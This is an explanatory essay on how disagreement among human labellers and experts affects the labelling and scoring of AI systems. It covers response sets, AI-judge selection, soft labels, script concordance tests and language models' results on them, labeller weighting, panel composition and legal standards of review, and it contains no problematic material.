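Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether people should establish the facts first and then apply the rule, or reach a verdict and then justify it. They point out that juries usually deliver a verdict without first reporting what they found to be true. Hart's warning about settling cases "in the dark" also favours the rule question, since a labeller asked only whether a dog is large doesn't know what will happen to the dog.

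The factual question is better if whoever makes the decision later will weigh the consequences. A vet who reports a dog's size to a housing committee should probably not adjust the answer to spare the owner, because the committee might then add its own leniency to the vet's. The factual question causes problems when nobody weighs the consequences, as when a developer collects descriptions and software turns every "yes" into a penalty.

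Balagopalan and colleagues strongly suspect that this is standard practice, because factual labels are cheap and developers can reuse them. They cite Perspective API, a tool that detects toxic comments, as an example, but say that developers disclose too little to show how common the practice is. They recommend that developers publish the exact questions they put to labellers. At a minimum, anyone using such a program to enforce a rule could test it on labels from people who were asked whether that rule had been broken.

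### Having to pick one answer

The options a labeller can choose from also affect the result. Suppose she is asked whether the comment "Nice work, genius" is toxic. She doesn't know who wrote it and thinks it could be friendly teasing or an insult, so both "yes" and "no" seem reasonable. Under *forced choice*, she has to pick one. If she can instead mark every answer she considers reasonable, the answers she marks form a *response set*, in this case "yes" and "no".

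Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, model how people's opinions turn into the ratings a developer sees:

1. Each labeller has a stable response set, which contains the answers she would accept if she considered the item carefully. People's sets can differ because they interpret the item or the question differently.
2. She may make an error, such as overlooking an answer that she would normally accept.
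3. If more than one answer remains, forced choice makes her pick one of them.

In symbols, the model is

*O* = *F* × *E* × *θ*

Here *θ* is the share of labellers with each stable response set, *E* is the chances that an error changes one set into another, and *F* is the chances that someone with a particular set picks each answer. The result, *O*, is the share of labellers who choose each answer. A developer who uses forced choice sees only *O* and usually has to guess the rest.

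This can hide a lot. In a small example, two panels of 100 people read the same comment. Nobody makes an error, and people who would accept either answer pick "yes" half the time.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Would accept only "yes, it is toxic" | 40 | 10 |
| Would accept only "no, it is not" | 60 | 30 |
| Would accept either | 0 | 60 |
| **Pick "yes" under forced choice** | **40** | **40** |
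| **Pick "no" under forced choice** | **60** | **60** |
| Include "yes" in their response set | 40 | 70 |

In Panel B, 10 people accept only "yes" and 60 accept either answer. Half of those 60 also choose "yes", which makes 40. The two panels therefore produce identical forced-choice data, even though Panel A is split between two firm opinions and most of Panel B thinks either answer is reasonable.

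Suppose a website hides a comment from children if more than half of readers could reasonably call it toxic. It should hide the comment if its readers resemble Panel B and leave it up if they resemble Panel A. The website can't work out which to do from forced-choice data, however many labellers it recruits. Recording the full 40–60 split as a soft label doesn't help either, because the split is the same for both panels.

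Errors can also produce a 40 to 60 split. In a third panel, 30 people might accept only "yes" and 70 only "no", but 10 of the 70 misread the question and answer "yes". The checks from the previous section, such as asking people to defend their answers, might catch those 10, but they would not reveal that someone in Panel B who defends her "no" would also have defended "yes".

The simplest remedy is to add a third option, "both answers are reasonable". Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if labellers never make errors, a developer can work out the response sets from single answers only when every possible response set has its own option. With the extra option, Panel B would divide 10, 30 and 60, which would clearly distinguish it from Panel A. The option's wording matters because a labeller might choose a vague "maybe" when she thinks there is a correct answer but lacks the information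 to find it.

The model makes the simplifying assumption that everyone with the same response set is equally likely to pick "yes" on a given item. But one moderator might call all doubtful comments toxic to be safe, while another lets them all through. Labellers in the VariErr experiment differed greatly in how strictly they judged explanations, so they probably resolve their doubts differently too. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that real labellers may break this assumption.

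### Choosing an AI judge

Developers increasingly use one language model, called an *AI judge*, to rate the outputs of others. To choose a judge, they usually collect human ratings for a sample of outputs and pick the model that agrees with those ratings most often. If the raters had to pick one answer per item, this method can favour the wrong judge.

Consider 100 comments and two possible judges:

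| Comments | People accept | People pick | Judge X accepts | Judge X picks | Judge Y accepts and picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 harmless | No | No | No | No | No |
| 20 sarcastic | Either | No | Either | Yes | No |
| 20 abusive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes for 15, no for 5 |

Judge X accepts exactly the same answers as people do and differs from them only in which answer it picks when it has to choose. Judge Y misses five abusive comments. But under forced choice, Judge X agrees with people on 80 comments and Judge Y on 95, so a developer would choose Judge Y.

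Now suppose the developer wants to flag all 40 comments that people could reasonably call toxic. Judge X would find all of them if the developer asked it for response sets, and Judge Y would find 15. If the developer wants to flag only the 20 comments that nobody could reasonably call harmless, Judge X is still better, because it would find all 20 and Judge Y would find 15.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters using 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. They considered judges used to decide which outputs to filter out and judges used to estimate how many outputs have a property such as toxicity. Judges chosen by the usual forced-choice methods performed as much as 31% worse than judges chosen using response sets. In an example from the documentation for the paper's software, the standard method ranked the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, fourth.

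These results depend partly on simulation. The existing human ratings were forced choices, so nobody knew which other answers people would have accepted. The researchers could ask the language models in both formats, but for the humans they had to try a range of assumptions, mainly about how often someone who picked one answer would also have accepted the other. In the toxicity example, none of the 60 people in Panel A who picked "no" would have accepted "yes", whereas 30 of the 60 in Panel B would have.

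The experiments therefore show that the usual method can fail badly under plausible assumptions, but not how often it fails with real raters. The 31% is the worst case reported. The nine models are also out of date, but a better judge wouldn't remove the problem, because the missing information is about what the human raters would have accepted.

Developers who already have forced-choice data don't need to start again. Guerdan and colleagues estimate that about 100 items rated in both formats are enough to reconstruct the missing response sets reasonably well. The developer still has to decide what share of people must accept "toxic" before an item counts as toxic, which is another value judgement about false alarms and misses. At a threshold of 50%, the comment that the two panels read is toxic for Panel B but not for Panel A. At 30% it is toxic for both, and at 80% for neither.

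### Getting honest response sets

Labellers told to "select all that apply" may not give a complete response set. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) cites survey research in which people tended to choose the first plausible option and give little thought to the rest. A labeller who does this makes something close to a forced choice, but the developer may believe that the labeller rejected every option left unselected.

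People consider the options more carefully if they have to answer yes or no to each one. That paper used this approach with 480 people identifying digits in images. For each digit from 0 to 9, labellers said whether the image could show that digit, with "unsure" as a third answer. This takes ten answers per image instead of one. The extra work is small for a question with only two possible answers, and Guerdan and colleagues suggest that response sets may be easier because labellers don't have to decide close calls.

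Guerdan and colleagues also argue that hasty response sets are good enough for choosing between judges, since the same human errors affect every judge's score. This is true of random slips, but their proof shows that the ranking can change if the errors push the human ratings towards one judge's answers. People who always stop at the first plausible option make that kind of error. If "no" comes first on the form, they will tend to leave out "yes", and a judge that rarely accepts "yes" will look better than it is. Varying the order of the options would reduce the problem.

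### One reading of a category, or each labeller's own

Developers also have to decide whose standard labellers should apply. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of instruction. *Prescriptive* instructions require labellers to apply one reading of a category, even if they disagree with it. *Descriptive* instructions encourage labellers to give their own view.

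Balagopalan and colleagues use the word "descriptive" differently, to mean their factual questions. They say that Röttger's two approaches are both descriptive in this sense, because in either case people judge whether a comment is hateful and not whether it breaks a policy. A developer therefore has two separate choices to make, and can combine them in four ways:

| | Labellers apply a written standard | Labellers apply their own standard |
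|---|---|---|
| **Question about a feature** | Is this an insult, as the guidelines define it? | Do you find this insulting? |
| **Question about a verdict** | Does this break the site's rule on insults? | Should the site remove this? |

The majority label for a comment could easily change with the question. People might agree that a joke about a politician meets the written definition of an insult, but not feel insulted by it or want the site to remove it. Each label would be a correct answer to its question. If a developer stored them all in one column headed "toxic", the labellers would seem to disagree.

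Prescriptive instructions suit tasks where one organisation has to apply one policy. If a website bans a list of slurs, two users who post the same slur should get the same treatment, whichever moderator sees it. A label that contradicts the guidelines is a mistake, even if the labeller thinks the guidelines are too strict. Disagreement among careful labellers is useful here because it shows where the guidelines are unclear.

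As with any fixed word list, though, a program can match every label and still let through a slur that the list leaves out.

Descriptive instructions suit a developer who wants to know what different people think. For example, a company might want to learn which jokes offend which users before it releases a chatbot that tells jokes. A labeller who says a joke offends her can be wrong if she misread it, but she isn't wrong just because most people found it funny.

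This approach needs many labels, because three labellers can't represent the opinions of a whole country. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, a survey of research that keeps labellers' differing views, cites an earlier review's conclusion that the data must include many good-quality judgements for each item.

Röttger and colleagues argue that developers should deliberately choose one approach. They found that many existing datasets were partly subjective because their creators had acknowledged labellers' opinions but not managed them. Suppose the only instruction is "Mark the comment if it is offensive." One labeller might try to guess the company's standard, while another uses her own. If they disagree, the developer can't tell whether one has misapplied a policy or they have different opinions, so the label is of little use for either purpose.

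Even with descriptive instructions, the preparation labellers receive can change their answers. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), researchers drew out some labellers' relevant life experience before asking them to rate how harmful items were. This group gave more ratings at both ends of the scale than other labellers did, with the largest difference at "clearly harmful". They were less than half as likely to rate an item as entirely irrelevant to their identity or experience. Their median session took 51 minutes, compared with 44 for the other labellers.

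The preparation may have helped people use knowledge they would otherwise have ignored, for example by recognising an insult they had once received. It may also have primed them to see harm where they would normally see none. The ratings alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Asking the same people to rate the items again a few months later, without the preparation, would show whether their views had lasted.

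## What can a system be scored against when no single label is right?

The developer has to turn people's answers into something to score a system against, and a single label can be an odd choice. For GoEmotions, a dataset of 58,000 Reddit comments, people tagged each comment with the emotions it conveyed. Two of the five people who read "Good because I've been waiting since September!" tagged it with approval, and no other emotion got more than one vote. The dataset keeps a tag if at least two people chose it, so the ground truth for this comment is "approval", even though three of the five people didn't choose it.

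In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, the epidemiologist Kucharski points out that a language model trained on these tags matched them better than 87% of the people who did the tagging. He thinks that at best the model had learned the researchers' rule for combining answers. A developer could instead aim to copy one named expert. An investment firm that wants its own economist's reading of the news can score a program against her alone, and a mismatch is then an error even if other economists would agree with the program. Most developers want a standard that depends less on one person, and they have several to choose from.

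### Soft labels

A *soft label* records the proportion of labellers who chose each answer. If six of ten moderators call a comment toxic, the soft label is 60% yes and 40% no. A program that gives probabilities can then be compared with the whole split, usually by *cross-entropy*:

cross-entropy = −Σ *p* ln *q*

Here *p* is the share of people who chose an answer, *q* is the probability the program gave it, and the sum runs over all the answers. Lower is better. The table scores four programs on this comment, with cross-entropy calculated first against the soft label and then against the majority label alone:

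| Program's answer (yes/no) | Accuracy | Cross-entropy, soft label | Cross-entropy, majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | Correct | Infinite | 0 |
| 99/1 | Correct | 1.85 | 0.01 |
| 60/40 | Correct | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 45/55 | Wrong | 0.72 | 0.80 |

Accuracy can't distinguish the certain program from the 60/40 program, which matches the moderators exactly, because both favour "yes". The certain program gets a perfect score against the majority label, but an infinite penalty against the soft label, because it rules out an answer that four people gave. The 60/40 program gets the best possible score against the soft label. The 45/55 program favours the minority answer, but its estimate of the split is much closer than the 99/1 program's.

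Two early datasets made this kind of scoring practical. CIFAR-10H (2019) contains about 50 people's labels for each of 10,000 small photographs, and ChaosNLI (2020) contains 100 labels for each of several thousand language items. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) cites two more recent results. Wright and Augenstein (2025) found that combining soft labels from crowds gave better estimates of uncertainty than majority labels did. Ni and colleagues (2026) found that large language models often failed to reproduce the pattern of human disagreement, especially on tasks that depend on emotion or context.

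A soft label's main weakness is that it treats every vote as a legitimate opinion. If the four moderators who said "no" had misread the comment, the best-scoring program would still be the one that gave "no" a 40% probability. The same thing happens with questions of fact. If six of ten radiologists see a tumour, a program that is 99% sure there is one gets a poor score of 1.85, even if a biopsy proves it right. A soft label also can't distinguish a panel that firmly disagrees from one that would mostly accept either answer, unless the labellers gave response sets.

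### Partial credit from a panel of experts

Medical schools have a test that gives part marks for minority opinions, called the *script concordance test*. Examinees read a short case, a possible diagnosis or treatment, and one new fact, then rate how the fact affects that option on a scale from −2 to +2. In an example from *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2018), a doctor is considering a brain abscess in a 63-year-old woman with weakness on her left side, and learns that she had dental work a month ago. An answer of −2 means that the dental work all but rules out an abscess, 0 means that it makes no difference, and +2 means that it makes an abscess all but certain.

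A panel of experienced doctors answers the same questions separately, and their votes become the scoring key. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, set out the usual formula:

credit for an answer = experts who chose it / experts who chose the most popular answer

Ten experts might vote on the abscess like this:

| Answer | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
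| Experts who chose it | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Credit | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |

An examinee who answers +1 gets full credit, one who answers +2 gets 0.6, and one who thinks the dental work makes an abscess less likely gets nothing. The final score is the average credit over all the questions, as a percentage.

Experts don't score 100% on these tests. Someone who answers like a typical member of this panel can expect to score 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.76 on the abscess question. *Summative assessment of 5th year medical students' clinical reasoning* (Duggan and Charlin, 2012) describes a real exam at the University of Adelaide in which the experts averaged 79%.

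Fournier and colleagues say that questions on which the panel partly disagrees separate experienced from inexperienced examinees better than questions on which everyone agrees. In the coin-toss model, split items barely distinguish an expert from a guesser because they have only two possible answers. These questions have five, so a novice can miss the panel's range altogether. Fournier and colleagues consider a question useless if the experts' answers are spread over the whole scale.

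### Language models on script concordance tests

In *Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning* (NEJM AI, 2025), McCoy and colleagues tested language models on 750 script concordance questions from ten datasets, nine of them previously unreleased. They compared the models' results with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified specialists).

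The final study tested ten models. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary for clinicians, lists five scores:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

An earlier version, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, also reported 58.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 54.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Models matched or beat the students on several exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

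The models also scored much lower than they usually do on multiple-choice medical exams. Some of that drop comes from the scoring method. Anyone who knows the answers can get a perfect score on a multiple-choice exam, but experts lose about a fifth of the marks on a script concordance test because they disagree with one another.

McCoy and colleagues found that the models were overconfident. They chose the ends of the scale too often and failed to recognise when a new fact should change nothing. The PcMED summary suggests that training models to reason step by step might make them less flexible about uncertain cases. But o3, a reasoning model, scored highest, so such training can't be the whole explanation.

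These models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones. The questions are still used, for example in *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls the format a "deliberately constrained proxy", because picking a number from −2 to +2 is not the same as explaining an uncertain case in words.

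*Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* (2026) compared more recent models with the St. Gallen panel, a group of experts who vote on questions about treating early breast cancer. The models agreed with the panel's first choice on 54% to 64% of questions, and with either of its top two choices on 77% to 89%. Counting two choices is a simple way to allow for disagreement, but it is generous on questions with few options, since a random guess among three options would count as agreement two-thirds of the time.

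### Why the middle of the scale pays

In *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) concluded that they could not recommend the usual method of scoring these tests. One of their objections is that it produces logically inconsistent scoring keys.

An exam question from Adelaide shows how bad a scoring key based on experts' votes can be. The examinee suspects a blood clot in the lung and is considering a ventilation-perfusion scan when a chest X-ray shows areas of collapse. The key gave equal credit for saying that the scan was now more useful and for saying that it was now less useful. Duggan and Charlin found that some of the experts didn't know that the scan is less accurate when the X-ray looks like this. The disagreement came from a mistake by part of the panel rather than a judgement call, and the examiners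 left the question out.

Lineberry and colleagues also object that studies of the test's reliability had ignored how much scores would change with a different panel, or with the same panel on a different day. Their most striking objection is that answers at the ends of the scale earn less credit on average than answers near the middle, so an examinee can gain marks by avoiding −2 and +2. In one exam they reanalysed, an examinee who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most of the people who took the test honestly.

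That exam had a panel of only eight. Lubarsky and colleagues repeated the check on three exams with at least 15 experts each:

| Exam | Average examinee | Answering 0 every time | Guessing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | 59.3 | 52.2 | 35.8 |
| Neurology | 67.9 | 53.2 | 35.9 |
| General surgery | 68.1 | 51.7 | 42.6 |

With larger panels, answering 0 every time no longer beats the average examinee, but it still scores far higher than guessing. In radiation oncology, it slightly beats the average medical student, who scored 51.6. Lubarsky and colleagues found no sign that real examinees were using this strategy.

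A language model that answers +2 whenever doctors answer +1 judges the direction of every new fact correctly but still loses marks. Some of the gap between the models and the doctors could therefore come from how the models use the scale. Scoring only the direction of each answer would show how much. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, a review of specialist exams in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, reports that Lineberry and colleagues recommend a three-point scale. However, guessing earns a higher score on that scale. In radiation oncology, the average score for random answers rose from 35.8 to 43.7 with three points.

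As another remedy, Lubarsky and colleagues removed questions whose most popular answer was 0. In the radiation oncology exam, answering 0 to every question scored more than two standard deviations below the average examinee once such questions made up less than 7% of the test. But these questions test whether someone can recognise an irrelevant fact. McCoy and colleagues found that the models were weak at this, so an exam without those questions would make overconfident models look better than they are.

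### Comparing a program with individual experts

A developer can also do without a scoring key and ask whether the program differs from the experts more than they differ from one another. The *discrepancy ratio*, which dates from 2020, is built on this idea. It can be written as

discrepancy ratio = average difference between the program and an expert / average difference between two experts

with both averages taken over all the items. A ratio below 1 means that the program is closer to the experts than they are to each other.

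If ten radiologists split 6–4 on an X-ray, two of them picked at random disagree 53% of the time. A program that gives the majority answer disagrees with four of the ten, or 40%. The ratio of the program's disagreement rate to the radiologists' on this X-ray is therefore 0.40 / 0.53 = 0.75. The program looks better than a radiologist only because it always gives the majority answer, which is also how a program can outscore every expert on accuracy.

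The ratio also makes programs look better than they are when the experts are careless. If every expert answered yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, two experts would disagree half the time, and so would any program and any expert. Every program would then have a ratio of about 1 and seem as good as an expert.

*General-purpose and medically adapted large language models versus oncologist consensus* (2026) had four models rate the quality of videos about cancer immunotherapy. On DISCERN, a questionnaire for judging health information, the experts differed from one another by 6.51 points. ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude were closer than that to the expert consensus, with average differences of 4.65 and 5.63 points, while MedGemma and Gemini were further away, at 13.58 and 16.11.

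ChatGPT-5.5 therefore seems to have done better than an expert, but the comparison is a little unfair to the experts. A consensus usually lies between the people who formed it, so it is easier to be close to it than to any one of them. If the consensus were the average of two experts' ratings and their errors were independent, a third expert of the same ability would differ from it by about 5.6 points. Claude would then be level with an expert, and ChatGPT-5.5 would still be ahead.

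Evaluators can also use disagreement among experts to estimate the highest achievable score. The research group Epoch AI describes a test in which models rate arguments. A model's score is the correlation between its ratings and the average expert rating, multiplied by 100. Four to six people independently rated about 50 of the arguments, and from their disagreements the test's creators estimate that the highest achievable score is about 85. A model that scores 80 is therefore about 5 points below the estimated maximum.

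### Giving some labellers more weight

The methods so far count every labeller equally. Bonagiri and colleagues instead estimate each labeller's habits, such as how often she accepts a bad answer, and use these estimates to interpret her votes. The method assumes that each item has a true level of quality that nobody observes directly. An item's credit is then

credit = Σ (probability of each level × value of that level)

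where the values might be 0 for incorrect, 0.5 for partly correct and 1 for correct.

A small example with only two levels shows how much the weighting can matter. Two of three labellers accept a chatbot's answer and the third rejects it. The two who accept it are lenient. They accept 90% of correct answers but also 60% of incorrect ones. The third is strict and reliable, and rejects 90% of incorrect answers and only 10% of correct ones. If half of all answers are correct, the chances of seeing these votes are:

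- with a correct answer, 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0405
- with an incorrect answer, 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.162

The probability that the answer is correct is 0.0405 / (0.0405 + 0.162) = 0.20. The majority vote would give the chatbot 1 point for this answer, and the weighted method gives it 0.2.

Dawid–Skene, a technique from 1979, also estimates labellers' habits, but the version Bonagiri and colleagues compare with their own method picks the most likely level for each item. Their method keeps the probabilities because it is meant to produce stable rankings of AI systems. They measure *stability* by ranking the systems with everyone's labels, ranking them again with labels from a random subset of labellers, and calculating how well the two rankings agree. A stability of 1 means the ranking never changes.

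The new method's gains are modest. On MT-Bench, where 65 people compared the answers of six early chatbots, labellers were unanimous on only 17% of the responses. The standard deviation of a system's rank was 0.26 places under majority vote, 0.22 under Dawid–Skene and 0.20 under the new method. With all the labellers included, majority vote and the new method ranked the six chatbots in the same order. On a small medical dataset with two labellers and 39 summaries, the new method was less stable than majority vote (0.59 against 0.50), probably because there were too few labels to estimate each person's labelling habits.

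In simulations, where the right answers were known, the new method and Dawid–Skene were almost equally stable, and Dawid–Skene estimated the systems' scores more accurately. With only three labels per item, even majority vote had a smaller error than the new method.

Stability is also a weak test of quality. A developer who always ranked the systems alphabetically would get a perfect 1.

The larger problem is that the method assumes each item has a true level. This is reasonable if labellers vary in care or strictness when judging something that has an answer. But if three moderators in ten consistently disagree with the rest because they have different values, the method is likely to treat them as unreliable and reduce their influence. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that the method could obscure genuine minority views if developers misapply it.

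### More items or more raters?

All of these methods need several labels per item, and labels cost money. A developer who can afford 1,000 labels could get one label for each of 1,000 items, or 20 labels for each of 50 items. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) compares the choice to reviewing a restaurant. A thousand people could each try one meal, or 20 people could all try the same 50 meals.

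A little statistics shows what the developer would be trading. Suppose raters accept 70% of a chatbot's answers on average, and the share who accept an answer varies between answers with a standard deviation of 30 points. The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, of two estimates:

| Items | Raters per item | Overall acceptance rate | Share who accept one answer that splits raters 60–40 |
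|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 | 49 |
| 200 | 5 | 2.4 | 22 |
| 50 | 20 | 4.4 | 11 |

More items give a better estimate of the overall rate, and more raters give a better estimate of how people divide over each answer.

Korn and Welty of Google Research reached a similar conclusion by simulation. They used real datasets, including 107,620 social media comments with toxicity ratings and 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. They varied the number of items and raters and checked how reliably each design detected a difference between two models. Adding items usually helped more than adding raters when the score was accuracy against the majority label, but adding raters was better when the score depended on the full range of opinion.

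They also found that the usual one to five raters per item is often too few, and that developers often need more than ten. About 1,000 labels in total could be enough if they are divided between items and raters in a way that suits the chosen measure, but with the wrong division, even more labels could produce unreliable results. Medical examiners had arrived at similar numbers. Fournier and colleagues cite research showing that a high-stakes script concordance test needs about 15 experts, and that more than 20 add little.

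### Who sits on the panel?

Adding raters makes the estimate of a group's opinion more precise, but it does nothing to correct that opinion. If the panel shares a prejudice, a program gains marks for sharing it too. Consider a comment containing a slur that only some people know. A program says with 90% confidence that the comment is toxic. Its score depends on how many of the ten moderators recognise the word and call the comment toxic:

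| Method | 2 of 10 recognise it | 6 of 10 recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | Wrong | Correct |
| Cross-entropy against the soft label (lower is better) | 1.86 | 0.98 |
| Script concordance credit | 0.25 | 1 |
| Discrepancy ratio (lower is better) | 2.25 | 0.75 |

The comment and the program are the same in both columns. Partial credit reduces the effect of an uninformed panel, but every method gives the program a worse score for using information that most of the panel lacked.

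In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) use the term *perspectival homogenization* for cases where some step in building or testing an AI system unjustifiably suppresses relevant disagreement. They cite systems that wrongly flagged posts in African American English as toxic and systems that failed to recognise homophobic posts as hate speech.

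They think disagreement has value when it improves what the group knows, but they don't think every minority opinion deserves to be kept. People with different backgrounds bring different information and are less likely to make the same mistakes. People who expect a challenge look harder for evidence. Disagreement among well-informed people is also a reason to be less confident in a label and in any program trained on it.

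All of this applies beyond matters of opinion. In one of their examples, an evaluator notices a privacy risk in an AI system's output because she knows about other datasets that someone could combine with it. Colleagues who don't know about those datasets would outvote her, and the developer might dismiss her label as an outlier.

For hate speech, Fazelpour and Fleisher draw on *standpoint theory*, a branch of feminist philosophy. A standpoint is a set of concepts and skills that people develop by thinking together about a form of oppression and resisting it. Members of the affected group are more likely to have one, but not automatically, and outsiders can acquire one. A developer who recruits labellers by ethnicity alone could therefore end up with a panel that is no better at recognising the slur, but wrongly believe that it is. Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest working with community leaders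 and advocacy organisations instead.

They also recommend asking labellers for their reasons, as VariErr did, but ideally in response to someone who disagrees. A label should count for less if the labeller has no evidence or reasons badly, and for more if several people reach it through different reasoning.

A small result from medicine suggests that scoring a model's reasons can show agreement that scoring only its labels would miss. *AcuityBench* (2026) tests how well models judge how urgently a patient needs care. A physician reviewed 20 of its most ambiguous cases and agreed with GPT-5.4's label in ten and with the expert panel's median answer in six. But the physician rated the model's explanation of what made each case uncertain at 4 or 5 out of 5, even in the ten cases where they chose different labels. In those cases, the physician and the model seem to have recognized the same difficulty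 but resolved it differently. The result comes from one reviewer and 20 cases, so it can't establish much.

Asking for reasons also means that somebody has to judge them. If the judges come from the same group as the original panel, whatever made the panel miss the slur may also make them find an unfamiliar reason unconvincing. Articulate people would have an advantage over people who are right but can't say why. Fazelpour and Fleisher offer a way of thinking about whose disagreement matters, but no formula for how much weight to give it, so a developer who follows them still has to decide.

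Defenders of panel scoring can reply that answering as experienced colleagues do is a large part of professional competence. *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009) found that average scores were 51.6 for students, 71.2 for residents and 76.7 for qualified oncologists. Training would be unlikely to bring people so much closer to the panel's answers if those answers were mere prejudice. The result is good evidence that the test measures something people learn in training, but it can't show that everything they learn is correct, since a profession can pass on its prejudices along with its knowledge.

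Another reply is that examiners can check the panel's answers. At Adelaide, reviewers compared the most popular answers with current medical evidence and excluded questions on which the experts' answers were scattered or split into two opposing groups. Checking against evidence works for the lung scan, where evidence showed which experts were wrong. It helps less with offensive jokes, where there may be nothing to check the panel's answers against. Excluding every question that divides the experts would also remove many of the judgement calls the test was supposed to cover.

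The most practical reply is to use more than one panel and report the scores separately. A company could score its moderation program against a general panel and against a panel of people whom the abuse targets. If the program scored 90% with the first and 60% with the second, the company would know it was failing the people targeted, which an average of 75% would hide. It would still have to decide which panel should count for more when they conflict. People who set medical exams face the same decision. Fournier and colleagues say that the choice of panel depends on what the test is for, using the example of a test of family doctors' knowledge of gynaecology, which could use a panel of gynaecologists or of family doctors who practise gynaecology.

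## How does the law separate error from discretion, and how do AI judges fare?

Judges who review another judge's decision on appeal may think they would have decided differently, but that alone doesn't mean the first judge made a mistake. American courts have developed tests for identifying such mistakes, and researchers have recently put AI models in the judge's place to see how they compare with human judges.

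### Rules and standards

A *rule*, such as "do not exceed 70 miles per hour", fixes in advance what counts as a breach. A *standard*, such as "drive reasonably", states a general aim and leaves someone to decide afterwards whether a person met it.

Suppose a driver does 85. Under the rule, an accurate speed reading proves a breach, so a magistrate who finds none because the road was empty has made a mistake. Under the standard, two careful magistrates could hear the same evidence and disagree.

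Each approach has a drawback. The speed limit penalises a driver who does 75 on a clear, empty road and permits one who does 69 in thick fog. Under the standard, a court can treat both drivers sensibly, but neither can be sure beforehand what it will accept. For several years in the 1990s, Montana had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars and required only a speed that was reasonable for the conditions. In 1998 the state's Supreme Court struck the law down in the case of a man ticketed for driving at 85, because drivers couldn't tell what speed would break it.

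Standards still have clear cases. Anyone would consider it unreasonable to drive at 120 past a school as children are leaving, so a system that called it reasonable would make a categorical error. Rules also have unclear cases, such as what counts as a vehicle under Hart's hypothetical ban on vehicles in the park.

### What an appeal court can correct

American appeal courts apply different tests to different parts of a trial judge's decision:

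| Type of ruling | Example | When the appeal court can overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| A question of law | Does this statute cover electric scooters? | If it disagrees |
| A finding of fact by the judge | Was the traffic light red? | If the finding is clearly wrong |
| A discretionary choice | How long should the sentence be? | If the judge abused the discretion |

Lawyers call the first test *de novo* review, because the appeal court considers the question afresh. Under the second, the appeal judges can reverse only if they are firmly convinced that the trial judge made a mistake. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), a sex discrimination case, the Supreme Court held that if the evidence permits two views, a trial judge's choice between them cannot be clear error.

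The third test allows a court to disagree with a ruling without calling it an error. In *Gall v. United States* (2007), a man had sold ecstasy as a student, left the drug ring voluntarily and become a carpenter. The federal sentencing guidelines recommended 30 to 37 months in prison, but the trial judge gave him 36 months of probation. The appeal court thought this too lenient and overturned it. The Supreme Court restored the sentence, holding that an appeal court can't overturn a sentence merely because it might reasonably have chosen a different one.

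A judge abuses discretion by misunderstanding the law, relying on a clearly mistaken fact, giving weight to something irrelevant, or choosing a result outside the reasonable range. The same outcome can therefore be an error or a permissible choice, depending on how the judge reached it. If the judge in Gall's case had given probation because he misread the guidelines as recommending no prison time, the appeal court could have sent the case back, even though he was free to give the same sentence for better reasons.

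These tests don't exactly match the difference between mistakes and judgement calls, because they also settle which court gets to decide. Whether the traffic light was red has a correct answer, but an appeal court defers to the trial judge on it because the trial judge heard the witnesses. On a question of law, three appeal judges may split two to one over the scooters, which suggests that competent lawyers can disagree about them, but the majority will still call the trial judge's answer an error. Dworkin would say that one side was right, while a sceptic would say that the appeal court just has the authority to choose.

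A bank could review its lending software in a similar way. A misread income is an error of fact, and demanding two years of credit history when bank policy requires one is an error of law. If the policy says only to "consider" credit history, the reviewer might disagree with the weight the software gave it without finding an error.

### GPT-4o and the war-crimes appeal

In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) gave American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal. The case was a real one from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, as the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) explains. The researchers changed two things, which produced four versions:

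- The defendant came across as either sympathetic or unsympathetic, through details that had no legal relevance.
- An earlier ruling, or *precedent*, either supported the lower court's decision or went against it.

Each judge saw one version. If the judges followed the law, how often they upheld the decision should have depended on the precedent and not on the defendant's character. Law professors surveyed for the study predicted that the precedent would matter more, but sympathy swayed the judges and precedent had no noticeable effect.

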